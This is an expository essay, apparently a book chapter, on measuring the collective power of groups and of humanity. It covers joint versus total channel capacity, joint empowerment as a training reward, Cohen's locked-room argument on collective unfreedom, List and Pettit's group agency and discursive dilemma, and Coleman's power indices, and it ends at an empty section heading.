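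Seshadri and colleagues overstate the gap when they write that the total capacity meanwhile falls to zero. Anna and Ben could agree beforehand to each toss a coin and submit either "1, guessing 1" or "2, guessing 2". They would then match half the time and convey up to 1.5 bits, however many other numbers the game allowed. But the ratio between the two capacities does grow without limit, because Anna and Ben can't convey more than about 1.6 bits when they choose independently.

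The search missed such cases because its agents had only two actions each. People have many more, and much of what they do works only if others do something specific in return, as with contracts, languages and money. So the choice between total and joint capacity could matter far more for humanity than the factor of two suggests.

Joint capacity is also easier to calculate than total capacity. A standard algorithm finds it, because the problem has no local maximum lower than the true one where a search could get stuck. The problem of finding total capacity does have such maxima, and Seshadri and colleagues cite a proof that computing it to high precision is NP-hard, meaning that an efficient method for all cases is unlikely to exist. Even joint capacity soon becomes unmanageable if one lists every combination of actions, since three hundred people with two options each have more combinations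 than there are atoms in the observable universe.

### Joint empowerment as a reward

The description of a group as "a single organism" comes from an attempt to train machines. Van der Heiden and colleagues wanted a reward that would make artificial agents pay attention to one another. Agents that learn together often come to rely on their partners' habits and fail when those habits change. The researchers' first idea was to reward each agent for how far others could influence its next action, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of agents. Joint empowerment was a cheaper substitute:

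$$\mathcal{E}^{J}(s_t)=\max_{\omega}I(S_{t+1};\mathbf{A}_t\mid s_t)$$

The bold A stands for all the agents' actions at time t, and ω for their policies, one per agent. The definition does not specify whether those policies may be correlated, so it fits either total or joint capacity. Van der Heiden and colleagues point out that the measure is an upper bound on any single member's empowerment. A group can therefore never score below its most powerful member, even if the rest are helpless.

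In one simulation, three agents had to spread out over three landmarks without colliding. A standard training method succeeded in 80.5% of episodes. Adding joint empowerment to the reward raised this to 95.9% and cut the collision rate from 53.3% to 13.3%. In a driving simulation with three cars, it cut the collision rate at junctions from 12.7% to 5.6%. The agents apparently learned to avoid crowded positions, where none has much room to manoeuvre. These results are good evidence that joint empowerment is useful as a training signal, but much weaker evidence that it measures a group's power, since a reward for keeping apart might have had similar effects.

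Joint empowerment also requires a lot of knowledge to calculate. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, a later version of their work on users and bystanders, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) point out that even to maximise a sum of individual empowerments, an assistant would need to know what each bystander can do, which may be unrealistic when there are several. Calculating the capacity of everyone's joint action requires that knowledge and a model of how the actions combine.

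### Four hundred gigabits per second

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Biological Humans Collectively Exert at Most 400 Gigabits/s* (2025), applies the single-agent view to all of humanity. It multiplies 50 bits per second, which it takes as the highest estimate of how much information one person can process, by 8 billion people. This gives at most 400 billion bits per second of "control over the world", even if humanity were a single rational agent and everyone's choices were independent of each other. The post links the idea to empowerment.

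The figure for one person comes from research on how fast people type, speak, play games and recognise images. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) puts a person's throughput at about 10 bits per second, while the senses take in at least a billion bits per second. With 10 bits instead of 50, humanity's limit would be 80 gigabits per second. These estimates count only differences that matter to the task. In typing, that includes which key someone presses but not slight differences in how hard they press it (*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, 2026). According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), Sauerbrei and Pruszynski accept a limit as low as 10 bits per second for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they think carries most of a person's information.

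For a measure of power, the narrower count is probably better, since few people would regard the exact swing of their arms as part of their control over the world. The larger problem is that multiplying one person's count by eight billion gives only an upper limit on what people put into the world. The capacity would reach that limit only if the whole world were like the two separate lamps, with each person's choices all leaving their own distinguishable traces. In an election with two candidates, a hundred million voters put in up to a hundred million bits, but the result carries at most one bit.

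The limit also treats all traces alike. If everyone alive decides each morning which shoe to put on first, and the outcome includes all those choices, humanity has 8 billion bits of capacity from shoes alone, even if it has no way to stop a war. To get a useful figure, one has to choose an outcome that matters, such as the climate or the number of countries at war, and measure the capacity from people's actions to that outcome.

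*Planetary Scale Information Transmission in the Biosphere and Technosphere* (2023) uses a different calculation and arrives at a similar number, about 320 gigabits per second for all communication between people. This does not confirm the estimate, because the paper also starts from the world's population and a rate of some tens of bits per second, in this case the rate at which people convey information in speech. The paper estimates that internet traffic in the late 2010s was more than a thousand times as much, which does not mean that the internet had a thousand times as much control over the world as the people using it.

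Another LessWrong post, *Information Throughput of Biological Humans*, gives figures of about 500 gigabits per second for humanity and roughly 100 megabits per second for the output of all the leading language models at the time. Its author sees little reason to compare the two directly, since both are upper limits. One commenter on the 400-gigabit post asked whether that figure was even small. At that rate, humanity can choose each second among a number of possibilities that takes about 120 billion digits to write.

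An objection from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares led to a correction of the 400-gigabit post. The post had opened by claiming that an agent making one binary choice per second can at best halve the set of possible worlds each second, by choosing the half it prefers. Soares imagines someone programming a superintelligent machine to do whatever is best according to the person who presses its "go" button. Pressing the button is one binary choice, yet that person may prefer the resulting world to far more than half of all possible worlds, because the machine keeps making choices on their behalf.

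The mathematics of capacity still holds under this objection. The button has two settings, so the channel from the button to the future carries 1 bit, however different the two futures are. But that bit does not limit how well a person can get what they want. The machine learns the person's wishes by some means other than the button, and those wishes and the machine's own choices determine the details of the resulting world.

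Something similar happens when a minister signs an order and leaves the details to officials. Delegating to other people doesn't distort the estimate, because their choices are already in the total, but a machine's choices are not included. The 400-gigabit figure is therefore least informative about people's ability to get what they want in a world where machines do much of the work. This is one reason to consider counting attainable goals instead of reachable outcomes.

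### What the members must already share

Joint capacity assumes that members can coordinate from moment to moment. Total capacity excludes such coordination, but its formula still takes the maximum over everyone's patterns of action at once, as if somebody had chosen them as a set.

The guessing game shows how much coordination this view assumes. If Anna and Ben have arranged nothing and each submits a number and a guess at random, both guesses are right one time in a hundred, and the information from their submissions to the screen is about 0.07 bits. To reach the total capacity of about 1.5 bits, they need to have settled on the same few submissions. To reach 6.64 bits, they need to know each other's number every time. Reaching 1.5 bits therefore takes only a convention settled beforehand, like keeping left on the road, while reaching 6.64 bits takes a new signal each time, like a traffic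 light.

Groups do not always find good patterns when each member looks after itself. Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, simulated 1,000 agents on a grid. Without organisation, agents averaged about 0.40 bits of empowerment. When each agent moved to wherever its own empowerment looked highest, the average rose only to between 0.53 and 0.60 bits, since agents that moved to better positions often hemmed in their neighbours. When Capdepuy instead evolved behaviour that raised empowerment across the population, agents with the same sensor averaged 1.38 bits. These figures are averages of individual empowerment, not capacities of the swarm, but they make it doubtful that a population would arrive unaided at the patterns that the formula for total capacity assumes.

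Advocates of the single-agent view can reply that capacity measures what a group could do, and that Anna and Ben could agree on a pattern even if they haven't. The strength of this reply depends on whether a failure to coordinate counts as a loss of power. It is more convincing for two people in the same room than for eight billion people who have no way of deciding anything together.

There is a further question about who has the extra power that coordination brings. Capdepuy and colleagues prove that if one already knows the common signal C, the most that the two agents' actions can add is the total capacity:

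$$\max I(A,B;Y\mid C)=C_{\text{total}}$$

Once the signal is known, the agents' remaining choices are independent, so they face the same problem as agents without a signal. Any capacity above the total is therefore information about the signal. With the lamp that needs matching switches, a pair of agents that always follows the signal conveys 1 bit, but someone who already knew the signal would learn nothing from the lamp.

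So it matters where the signal comes from. If Anna and Ben settle each setting by discussion, they control the lamp together. If Ben gives the orders, Ben controls it. If both copy a tossed coin, nobody does. The joint capacity is 1 bit in every case, because the formula covers all the ways of setting the switches but leaves out who sets them. Applied to humanity, it would give the same figure for a world that governs itself by agreement and a world under one dictator, if the same combinations of actions were possible in both.

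One can defend this result for the dictator, who is a member of humanity, and leave it to an individualist measure to show who holds the power. This defence fails when the signal comes from outside the group. If everyone on Earth followed an outside party's instructions, humanity's joint capacity could be as high as ever even though humanity decided nothing.

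## The view that a group can be unfree without being an agent

Joint capacity depends on which combinations of actions are possible, and a combination can be impossible even if nobody could ever have chosen it. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen built an account of unfreedom on facts of this kind. In *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983), he asked whether capitalism forces workers to sell their labour. Defenders of capitalism say it does not, because a worker can leave the working class by saving, borrowing and buying a small business. Cohen largely accepted this, since he thought that Britain had more such exits than workers trying to use them. But he argued that the workers were still unfree as a group, and he used an imaginary prison to show how.

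### Ten people and one key

Ten people are locked in a room with a single heavy key. Any of them can pick up the key and, with some effort, get out. But a gaoler has rigged the door so that once one person leaves, it shuts and nobody still inside can ever open it.

None of the ten tries to leave. Cohen says their reasons don't matter. They may like the room, be too lazy, or wrongly expect the others to stop them. He also assumes that if one did go for the key, the rest would not interfere.

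Clara, for example, is free to use the key, since the other nine are not going to use it. Nobody is forcing her to stay. The same is true of each of the others, but each is free to leave only if nobody else does, so at least nine people will remain in the room whatever happens.

Cohen calls this collective unfreedom. A group is collectively unfree to do something if its members cannot all do it. This definition also covers people in a sealed room that nobody can leave, but calling that group unfree adds nothing to saying that each prisoner is unfree. The locked room is more interesting because more people are individually able to leave than can all do so.

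Cohen also proposes measuring collective unfreedom by dividing the largest number of members who could perform the action by the number in the group. The smaller this ratio, the greater the collective unfreedom. In the locked room, the ratio is one tenth.

Group unfreedom is a separate notion that concerns what people can only do as a group. The proletariat may be free to overthrow capitalism even though no single worker is. So the class might be able to abolish the system that keeps its members workers, even if they could not all escape by becoming shopkeepers.

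### Eleven outcomes instead of 1,024

*Does collective unfreedom matter?* compares Cohen's room with one in which everyone can leave in turn. We can measure empowerment in bits in both rooms by treating who is outside at the end as the outcome. If the other nine people stay put, Clara can bring about two outcomes in either room, one with her outside and one with everybody inside. Her individual empowerment is therefore 1 bit in both rooms, and so is everyone else's. Any aggregate of these ten figures is the same for the two rooms, however much weight it gives to inequality.

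When everyone may leave, each of the ten can end up inside or outside, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible outcomes and the joint capacity is 10 bits. When only one may leave, there are 11 possible outcomes, because either nobody leaves or one of the ten does, and the joint capacity is log₂ 11, or about 3.46 bits.

The door, rather than any difficulty in coordinating, causes most of this loss. Suppose each person independently goes for the key with probability 1/8, and chance decides who gets it if several try. Together, the ten still have about 2.8 bits, whereas in the open room they have all 10 bits without any coordination.

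In cases of group freedom, individual capacities measured in bits add up to less than the joint capacity, whereas in Cohen's room they add up to more. If a door opens only when ten people push it at once, each person has 0 bits while the others stand idle, but the ten together have 1 bit.

Joint capacity and Cohen's ratio can disagree about how bad a restriction is:

| How many of the ten may leave | Cohen's ratio | Possible outcomes | Joint capacity (bits) |
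|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 11 | 3.46 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 56 | 5.81 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 638 | 9.32 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 1,023 | 9.999 |
| 10 | 1 | 1,024 | 10 |

With five exits, half the prisoners must stay behind, yet the capacity is within one bit of its maximum because most combinations of people inside and outside are still possible. With nine exits, the only impossible outcome is that everybody gets out, and losing it reduces the capacity by about a thousandth of a bit. That figure describes the loss poorly if this outcome is the one people care about. Cohen suggests that the prisoners may feel solidarity, so that no one would be satisfied to escape while others stayed behind. For such people, nine exits are hardly better than none. The ratio does better here because it measures how many people can perform a single action, but somebody must first choose the action.

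Neither measure requires the prisoners to share a purpose, have a way of making decisions together, or even know of one another. If the gaoler put them in ten separate cells and wired the doors so that opening one sealed the rest, there would still be 11 possible outcomes. The view's main contribution to measuring the power of humanity is that one can work out which combinations of people's actions are possible, and count the outcomes, without supposing that humanity has a mind. The philosopher Frank Hindriks objects that a mere collection has no freedom to lose, but the number of possible outcomes is the same even if he is right about the word "freedom".

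### Telephones and a hotel coach

In *Against Cohen On Proletarian Unfreedom*, John Gray (1988), who thinks that capitalist institutions best promote freedom, replies to Cohen. His counterexample, as Schmidt relates it, is a telephone system that may be unable to carry calls from all, or even most, of its subscribers at once. People do not usually conclude that this makes telephone users unfree as a class. Gray thinks that if Cohen's definition implies that they are unfree, something is wrong with the definition.

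Cohen discusses a similar case, in which a hotel with a hundred guests offers a coach trip to the first forty who apply, and only thirty want to go. Each guest is free to go, but they cannot all go. Cohen insists that they are unfree as a group, although this sounds odd. A person locked in a room is unfree to leave even if she doesn't want to, and he sees no reason to treat a group differently.

He grants that the unfreedom may be merely technical. Hotels usually hire coaches to suit the demand, so if all hundred guests had wanted to go, there would probably have been more seats. If there is only one coach in town, the limit is real. The same distinction applies to telephones. If the company adds lines as calls increase, its subscribers' unfreedom is merely technical, but the limit becomes serious during an earthquake, when everyone rings home and nobody can add lines in time.

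Measuring joint capacity in bits helps explain why the coach seems so harmless. Its forty seats rule out about 97% of the possible combinations of which guests go and which stay, but they reduce the joint capacity only from 100 bits to about 95.

Gray's example also depends on a comparison. Suppose ten subscribers share a line that carries one call at a time. At any moment there are 11 possibilities, as in Cohen's room, so the capacity is 3.46 bits. But removing the line would reduce the capacity to zero, whereas removing the gaoler's devices would raise the prisoners' capacity to 10 bits. So one can agree with Gray that the telephone system makes nobody unfree and still say that its users cannot all call at once.

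The telephone example also differs from Cohen's room because a line becomes free again when a call ends. Over ten periods, any combination of the ten subscribers can therefore have made a call, which gives the full 10 bits. In Cohen's room, the door shuts for good, so waiting does not help. To show that collective unfreedom is trivial, an objector would need an example in which the opportunity does not come back.

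### Freedom only if everyone can use it

An individualist could respond to Cohen by redefining individual freedom so that you are free to do something only if others can do it at the same time. Schmidt calls this the Compossibility Response ("compossible" means possible together). Under this definition, nobody in Cohen's room is free to leave but everybody in the open room is, so the rooms differ in how free the individuals in them are.

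Schmidt rejects this response because of Gray's telephone example. The response implies that no subscriber is free to make a call, even when every line is idle, and that Clara isn't free to leave the room, even though she could walk out now. A weaker version requires only that a certain proportion of the group could act together, but someone has to choose that proportion, and this version may still count people as unfree to do things they can plainly do.

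Compossibility is more plausible as a standard for laws. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) requires it of the basic liberties, the choices that matter most for living well in a given society, such as speaking, moving house or making contracts. He argues that the law should define each of these so that everyone can enjoy it at the same time. That is a reason to design rights this way, but it doesn't imply that a person who can leave a room is unable to leave it.

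### A prison without a gaoler

A cave could trap people in the same way as Cohen's room if its mouth collapsed behind the first person to leave, but nobody would be responsible. Many liberal theories of freedom count only constraints that other people impose, so on those theories the people in the cave may be unlucky but not unfree. One could likewise object that workers are not unfree, since nobody in particular has decided how many of them can leave their class.

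*Are Workers Forced to Work?* (Ehring 1989) lists four answers that Cohen gives to the objection about workers. First, people can be forced without another person forcing them. Second, if a human agent is necessary, the workers who leave may be that agent, because they close exits behind them. Third, capitalists may also be that agent when they enforce their property rights. Fourth, even if none of this amounts to unfreedom, the workers still suffer from a regrettable collective inability.

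Cohen's last answer is enough for a measure of power. The cave has 11 possible outcomes, like the room, so the capacity is the same whether a gaoler or a weak roof limits it. The cause matters for deciding whom to blame and what to change.

### Leaving at the others' expense

Matthew Kramer, another theorist of freedom, keeps individualism by looking more closely at what each prisoner is free to do. As Schmidt reports it, his argument starts from Ian Carter's idea that we should measure a person's freedom by the combinations of things she can do. A gunman who demands your money or your life leaves you free to keep either one, but not both.

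If a guard moves Clara from the open room to Cohen's, she loses the freedom to leave without trapping the others and gains the freedom to leave and trap them. If we only count her options, she is as free as before. But Kramer holds that a person's freedom also depends on the quality of her options, and that it is worse to be able to leave only by trapping nine other people. So Clara is less free in Cohen's room, and so is everyone else there.

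Anyone who measures individual power in bits cannot use this reply. Channel capacity counts distinguishable outcomes without ranking them, so Clara has 1 bit both before and after the move. Carter himself rejects the idea that quality matters, and without that idea, counting outcomes provides no argument against Cohen's room.

Schmidt accepts Kramer's assumptions but thinks they miss half of what is wrong. Other people's freedom depends on what Clara does, but hers also depends on what they do. Schmidt separates these two kinds of dependence with a case called Just Sentence. You are an innocent person in a prison with nine convicted felons. If anyone leaves, each remaining felon will serve the sentence he deserves, but you, if you are still there, will be imprisoned for life. You must wait two hours before you may leave, while the felons may leave at once. None of them does.

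You would do nothing wrong by leaving, because the felons would get only what they deserve. Kramer therefore has no reason to call your option bad. Yet for two hours, the rest of your life depends on whether nine other people choose to stay.

The two-hour wait complicates the example a little. It stops you from protecting yourself by leaving first, but it also stops you from leaving at all for a while, which is an ordinary restriction on your freedom. Comparing Just Sentence with a prison that has the same wait and a door that stays open removes this problem. You would depend on the other nine in Just Sentence but not in that prison, so the objection to Kramer succeeds. However, it applies to only one individualist reply, and there may be a better one.

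### Whether the prisoners dominate one another

Schmidt's own reply draws on republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy in which freedom means non-domination. On this view, you are unfree if someone else has the power to interfere in your choices more or less at will, even if they never use it. Pettit gives the example of an employer who could fire you for your political opinions but lets you say what you like at election time, so that you can speak only because the employer permits it.

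In Cohen's room, Clara can take away nearly all of the others' freedom by walking through the door, and each of them can do the same to her. Schmidt concludes that every prisoner lives under the dominating power of the rest. Their equal power over one another doesn't cancel this domination. Since nobody in the open room has this power, each person is freer there, and individualism ranks the two rooms correctly.

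Domination comes in degrees, depending on how many options another person could take away and how well you can control their power to do so. A friend has the power to visit you, but you can shut the door on her, ask her to leave, or call the police if she breaks in. Once one prisoner has left, the others have no such remedies. Clara could protect herself beforehand by leaving first, but that would imprison the other nine for ever. Schmidt compares her to a woman whose only way to stop a man humiliating her in public is to shoot him. We would not say that she controls his behaviour, or that she consents to it by not shooting.

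A liberal might try to describe this dependence as a risk. *Measuring Specific Freedom* (2006) proposes measuring a person's freedom to perform an action as a conditional probability of success. Suppose each of the other nine people tosses a coin to decide whether to try for the key, and one of those who try gets it at random. If Clara tries, she gets out about 20% of the time in Cohen's room, compared with 100% in the open room. Her power over whether she gets out falls from 1 bit to about 0.11 bits. But Cohen assumes that nobody else will try, so her chance of success is 100% in both rooms. Schmidt's account has the advantage of detecting her dependence even when there is no risk.

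It also accounts for Gray's telephone example. One subscriber can't stop another from making a call. Blocking the call would take a great many subscribers acting together, and they are not organised to do so. Schmidt therefore thinks that subscribers have extremely limited power over any one caller, while the network greatly extends what each person can do.

This answer depends on whether a group that does not yet exist can dominate anyone. Niko Kolodny, a critic of republicanism, argues that if enough people could join forces to interfere with you, republicans must say that those people already dominate you, so nobody could ever be free. Pettit replies that this confuses being under an agent's power with the possibility that such an agent will come to exist. In one of his examples, you walk into a café full of hostile racists. They dominate you as a group if each knows that the others would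 back him up in taunting you or ordering you out. Without that knowledge, there is only a danger that they will come to dominate you.

Pettit's reply supports Schmidt on telephones but creates a difficulty in other cases. Suppose a hall has 1,000 people and 100 exits, and each exit closes for good behind the first person to use it. No one person can trap the others by leaving. That would take 100 people, and if they have no plan and don't expect support from one another, they are not a group that dominates anybody. So on Pettit's account, nobody in the hall is less free than if all the exits stayed open. Yet at least 900 people must remain, the same proportion as in Cohen's room, and the joint capacity falls from 1,000 bits to about 465. A republican could avoid this result by counting groups that might form, but then the telephone subscribers would dominate one another too.

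Domination can also be absent from Cohen's original room. Pettit holds that people have a power of interference only if they know that they have the means to interfere. Suppose the gaoler has told nobody that the door will shut for good. The prisoners then don't dominate one another in Pettit's sense, even though only one of them can leave. Schmidt could use a theory of domination without this condition, since he relies on Pettit's mainly for detail. Even so, the example shows that domination and collective unfreedom are different things, because what the prisoners know affects whether they have power over one another but not how many of them can leave.

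### From the room back to the workers

Schmidt concedes that his solution to the locked room does not apply to Cohen's workers. A worker who opens a shop does not imprison all the rest, and if anyone dominates workers, it is more likely to be their employers. He therefore gives other reasons for their unfreedom. Workers who try to move up have to work harder, spend less and borrow more than people who are already well off, and they are less likely to succeed. They also depend on university admissions officers, scholarship funds and employers, whose decisions they have little control over.

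Ehring also looks for the loss of freedom in the individual worker, and doubts that Cohen has shown that each worker is free. He describes a prison that lets inmates out for six months if they work hard and save. Those who do well outside enter a lottery for permanent release, and everyone else returns to prison, as do those who lose the lottery. The overall chance of permanent release is 5%. Although these inmates are free to leave temporarily, in an important sense they are not free to leave for good. Ehring thinks that workers who start small businesses are often in this position.

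This is a serious objection to Cohen's description of capitalism, but it does not affect the locked room, where by assumption anyone who gets out stays out. The individual disadvantages that Schmidt and Ehring describe also do not replace the fact Cohen pointed to. Suppose the number of small businesses an economy can support fell by half but still exceeded the number of workers trying to start one. Each worker's costs, chances and dependence on others could stay the same, but the number who could leave their class together would have halved.

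## The view that only organised groups have control

*Does collective unfreedom matter?* reports that Hindriks would ascribe freedom or unfreedom only to groups that can make decisions. Hindriks objects to Cohen on this ground, because neither Cohen's prisoners nor workers as a class can decide anything as a group.

Hindriks uses "a group's freedom" to mean the freedom of an organised body to perform a joint action. The freedoms of the group's members are neither necessary nor sufficient for it. A company may be free to sell a factory even though no employee is. Every member of an orchestra may be free to play on Friday, yet the orchestra can't perform if it has no way of choosing a programme.

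The same reasoning applies to control. Traffic warms a city centre, but few people would say that the drivers control its temperature, because nobody adjusts, or could adjust, the number of journeys to reach a particular temperature. If control requires this kind of adjustment, an unorganised collection of people can have enormous effects without having control. Humanity might then have no collective control to lose, and the fear of losing it would be a fear about what will happen to individuals, or to states, companies and other organisations.

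### What makes a group an agent

List and Pettit's book *Group Agency* (2011) gives three conditions for agency, which *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) summarises. An agent must have beliefs or other states that represent how things are; desires or preferences; and a capacity to process these and act on them. The conditions don't include having a brain or being conscious, so List and Pettit can argue that companies, parties, churches and universities meet them.

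Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, explains how flexible a system must be to count as an agent. A sunflower reliably turns towards the sun, but this behaviour is too simple to make it an agent. A robot that sets fallen bottles upright is an agent, because it registers each bottle's size, shape and position and adjusts its movements to suit.

A group can act together without being flexible in this way. In one of Pettit's examples, people on a beach form a human chain and rescue a child from the water. Nothing about the group determines what it would have done if there had been a life raft, or if the same people had been out hiking and the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff. One could only guess what plan such helpful individuals would have come up with. A company, by contrast, has procedures that would produce a plan in either case.

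Members of a group agent must also knowingly go along with the roles it gives them, even if unwillingly. Pettit includes workers who take a job because the alternative is starvation. Finally, the group needs a voice, which may be a single spokesperson's or one the members construct together, so that it can make commitments and honour them.

List (2023), in *Do group agents have free will?*, argues that organised groups can even have free will, which on his account requires that an agent's history sometimes leaves at least two courses of action open to it. If so, an organised group meets the assumption that there is a single chooser, which is the assumption that fits humanity worst. One can then treat the group's resolutions as its actions and measure the channel capacity from them to what happens next. A town council that can adopt any of eight budgets, each with a different result, has 3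 bits of empowerment from its budget.

### Three judges and a contract

To have beliefs it can act on, a group has to turn its members' opinions into a consistent set of its own. List and Pettit (2002) show in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that this is harder than it looks. They start with a problem that legal scholars had noticed in courts with several judges.

Suppose a defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it, and not otherwise. Three judges vote as follows:

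| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent, but majorities hold that there was a contract, that the defendant broke it, and that the defendant is not liable. If the court votes only on liability, the defendant pays nothing. If it votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion from them, the defendant has to pay. List and Pettit call the general problem the discursive dilemma.

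This need not be rare. If each judge's opinion on each premise were decided by a coin toss, it would happen in 6 of the 64 possible cases, or about 9%. In a very large group whose opinions were decided the same way, it would happen close to 25% of the time.

The questions can come up at different times. List and Pettit describe a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September, it has to decide whether to cut other spending. A majority may well vote against those cuts, which would leave the party with a programme that nobody could carry out.

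### The impossibility theorem

One might hope to fix this with a better voting rule. List and Pettit prove that no rule of a very broad kind will do. They assume that each member's set of judgments is complete (for each proposition, the member accepts either it or its negation), consistent, and deductively closed, which means that the member also accepts whatever follows from the set. They want the group's judgments to have the same three properties, and they place three conditions on the rule:

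- *Universal domain*: the rule works for any combination of rational opinions that members might have.
- *Anonymity*: it makes no difference which member holds which opinions.
- *Systematicity*: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on who accepts that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

The theorem is that no rule satisfies all of these conditions if a group of two or more members has to judge at least two separate propositions, their conjunction and its negation.

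The court shows why. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that whether the court accepts a proposition can depend only on how many judges accept it. In the table, exactly two judges accept that there was a contract, exactly two accept that there was a breach, and exactly two accept that there were not both. The court must therefore accept all three propositions or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness forces it to accept that there were both a contract and a breach, which implies that there was a contract, a proposition it has not accepted. A similar arrangement of opinions creates the same problem for any larger group with an odd number of members, and in an even-sized group a tie is enough to create it.

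The theorem implies that groups can't be guaranteed to be consistent, not that they usually contradict themselves. List and Pettit describe several ways in which real groups avoid contradiction, each of which requires giving something up.

A group can give up universal domain if its members' opinions fall into a certain pattern. One such pattern occurs when an odd number of people can be lined up so that, for each proposition, all the supporters are on one side of all the opponents. Majority voting then reproduces the opinions of the person in the middle. Debate may bring a group closer to this pattern, but it isn't guaranteed to.

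Giving up anonymity allows one person's judgments to count as the group's. Most groups that want both consistency and a say for everyone give up systematicity instead, by voting on the premises and accepting whatever conclusions follow. They then have to agree on which propositions are the premises, and members may disagree about whether a given proposition is a premise or a conclusion.

A group can also give up completeness by endorsing only what nearly everyone accepts. If it has three questions to settle, requiring support from more than two thirds of the members is enough to prevent contradictions. In a court of three, all the judges would have to agree, so the court in the table would endorse nothing. List and Pettit remark that in most situations a group like this would be in "a state of suspended animation".

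### What the members think and what the group thinks

Because of these compromises, one cannot work out a group's view on a question by asking its members that question. In one of List and Pettit's examples, the three employees who own a company decide whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a guard against electrocution. They have agreed to do so if three conditions hold: the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different condition, so two of the three accept each one. If they vote on each condition separately, the company will buy the guard, although all three employees think it should not.

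Suppose instead that all three employees thought the danger was trivial. They would again all oppose buying the guard, but this time the company would not buy it.

List takes results like this to support treating some groups as agents in their own right, since a description of the group is then more than shorthand for a simple summary of its members' views. This argument has limited force against individualism about collective power, because the owners' opinions on all the premises, together with the procedure, still determine what the company decides. The example is also about what a group believes, while Heitzig and Potham's axiom is about how much a group can do. Still, the example shows that any account of an organised group's power has to include its procedure, because the same people with the same opinions can reach different decisions under different procedures.

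### Measuring a group's power from its decision rule

The sociologist James Coleman proposed a way to measure what the procedure contributes in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968), which appeared in its best-known form in 1971. Leech (2002), in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices*, sets out the formulas. If a group has n members who each vote yes or no, there are 2ⁿ combinations of votes. Let w be the number of combinations that pass the motion, and η the number of those that would no longer pass it if member i switched to no. Then

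$$A=\frac{w}{2^n}\qquad P_i=\frac{\eta_i}{w}\qquad I_i=\frac{\eta_i}{2^n-w}$$

A is the group's power to act, measured as the share of all combinations of votes that pass a motion. P is a member's power to prevent action, the chance that a passed motion would have failed without that member's vote. I is a member's power to initiate action, the chance that a failed motion would have passed if that member had supported it.

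Five voters can cast 32 combinations of yes and no votes. Under majority rule, 16 of them pass the motion, so the group's power to act is 0.5. A member is pivotal when exactly two of the other four vote yes, which happens in six ways, so her power to prevent action is 6/16, or 0.375. Under unanimity, only one combination passes the motion, so the group's power to act falls to 1/32, while each member's power to prevent action rises to 1.

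| Votes needed, out of 5 | Power to act | Power to prevent | Power to initiate | Information if votes are random (bits) | Channel capacity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.969 | 0.032 | 1 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.813 | 0.154 | 0.667 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.188 | 0.667 | 0.154 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 1 | 0.032 | 0.20 | 1 |

The channel capacity from the votes to the result is 1 bit under every rule, because capacity is the maximum over all patterns of voting, and there is always a pattern that passes the motion half the time. Under unanimity, this happens even without coordination if each member independently votes yes 87% of the time. Coleman's measure instead assumes a fixed pattern, in which every member is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the rest. Unlike capacity, it therefore reflects how hard it is to get five people to agree.

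Leech defends the assumption of random votes as a way of describing members' rights. Each member may vote either way, so the calculation treats every combination of votes as equally likely, even though people don't really vote at random. This is reasonable for comparing constitutions. But the figures change a great deal if votes are correlated. If the five voters always agreed and were as likely to support a motion as to oppose it, motions would pass half the time even if the rule required unanimity. Working out what a particular group can do therefore requires an estimate of how its members' opinions are correlated, and Leech acknowledges that the random-voting assumption can be replaced with more realistic ones.

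A group can also have a high power to act without having much control. The top row of the table fits a fire alarm that any of five people can set off. It also fits Leech's case of farmers who own land along a stream, any one of whom can pollute it. With five farmers, the group's power to pollute the stream is 31/32 by Coleman's measure. If we instead describe the decision as keeping the stream clean, which takes all five, their power to act is 1/32. The information measure avoids this problem because it is 0.20 bits under either description. It is greatest under majority rule, when the result is hardest to predict without seeing the votes.

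Coleman's measure of power to act also doesn't depend on who decides. If one of the five voters is a dictator, 16 combinations pass the motion, the same number as under majority rule. The members' powers show the difference, since the dictator's powers to prevent and to initiate are both 1 and everyone else's are 0.

A group may decide easily and still have no effect. Coleman's power to act measures how easily votes produce a resolution, and the capacity from resolutions to outcomes measures how much resolutions affect what happens. A student union that passes motions about foreign wars by simple majority has a power to act of about 0.5 but no influence on the wars.

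### What a veto costs

A veto over a group's decisions is worth less than it seems, because it usually comes with a rule that makes it harder for the group to act. Leech shows that a member's chance of being pivotal, when the others vote at random, is 2PA, where A is the probability that a proposal passes if everyone votes at random, and P is the probability that the member could have blocked it, given that it passes. For five voters, this chance is 0.375 under majority rule and 0.0625 under unanimity, even though unanimity gives every member a veto.

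John Maynard Keynes made the same point during the negotiations that created the International Monetary Fund. The United States was to have 33% of the votes and wanted major decisions to require 80%, so that it could block them. Keynes replied that the rule would limit America's power to get changes as much as it would increase its power to stop them. The Americans got the 80% rule. Leech calculates that at the 85% now required for special decisions, the Fund's five largest members have close to zero power by every measure, except that the United States has total power to prevent action.

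The United Nations Security Council is in much the same position. It originally had 11 members, and a resolution needed seven votes, including those of all five permanent members. If we count abstentions as votes against, 57 of the 2,048 possible combinations of votes pass a resolution, or 2.8%. After the Council grew to 15 members and began to require nine votes, the share fell to 2.6%. Coleman therefore described the original Council as nearly immobilised and found that enlargement had reduced its power further.

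### The Council of the European Union

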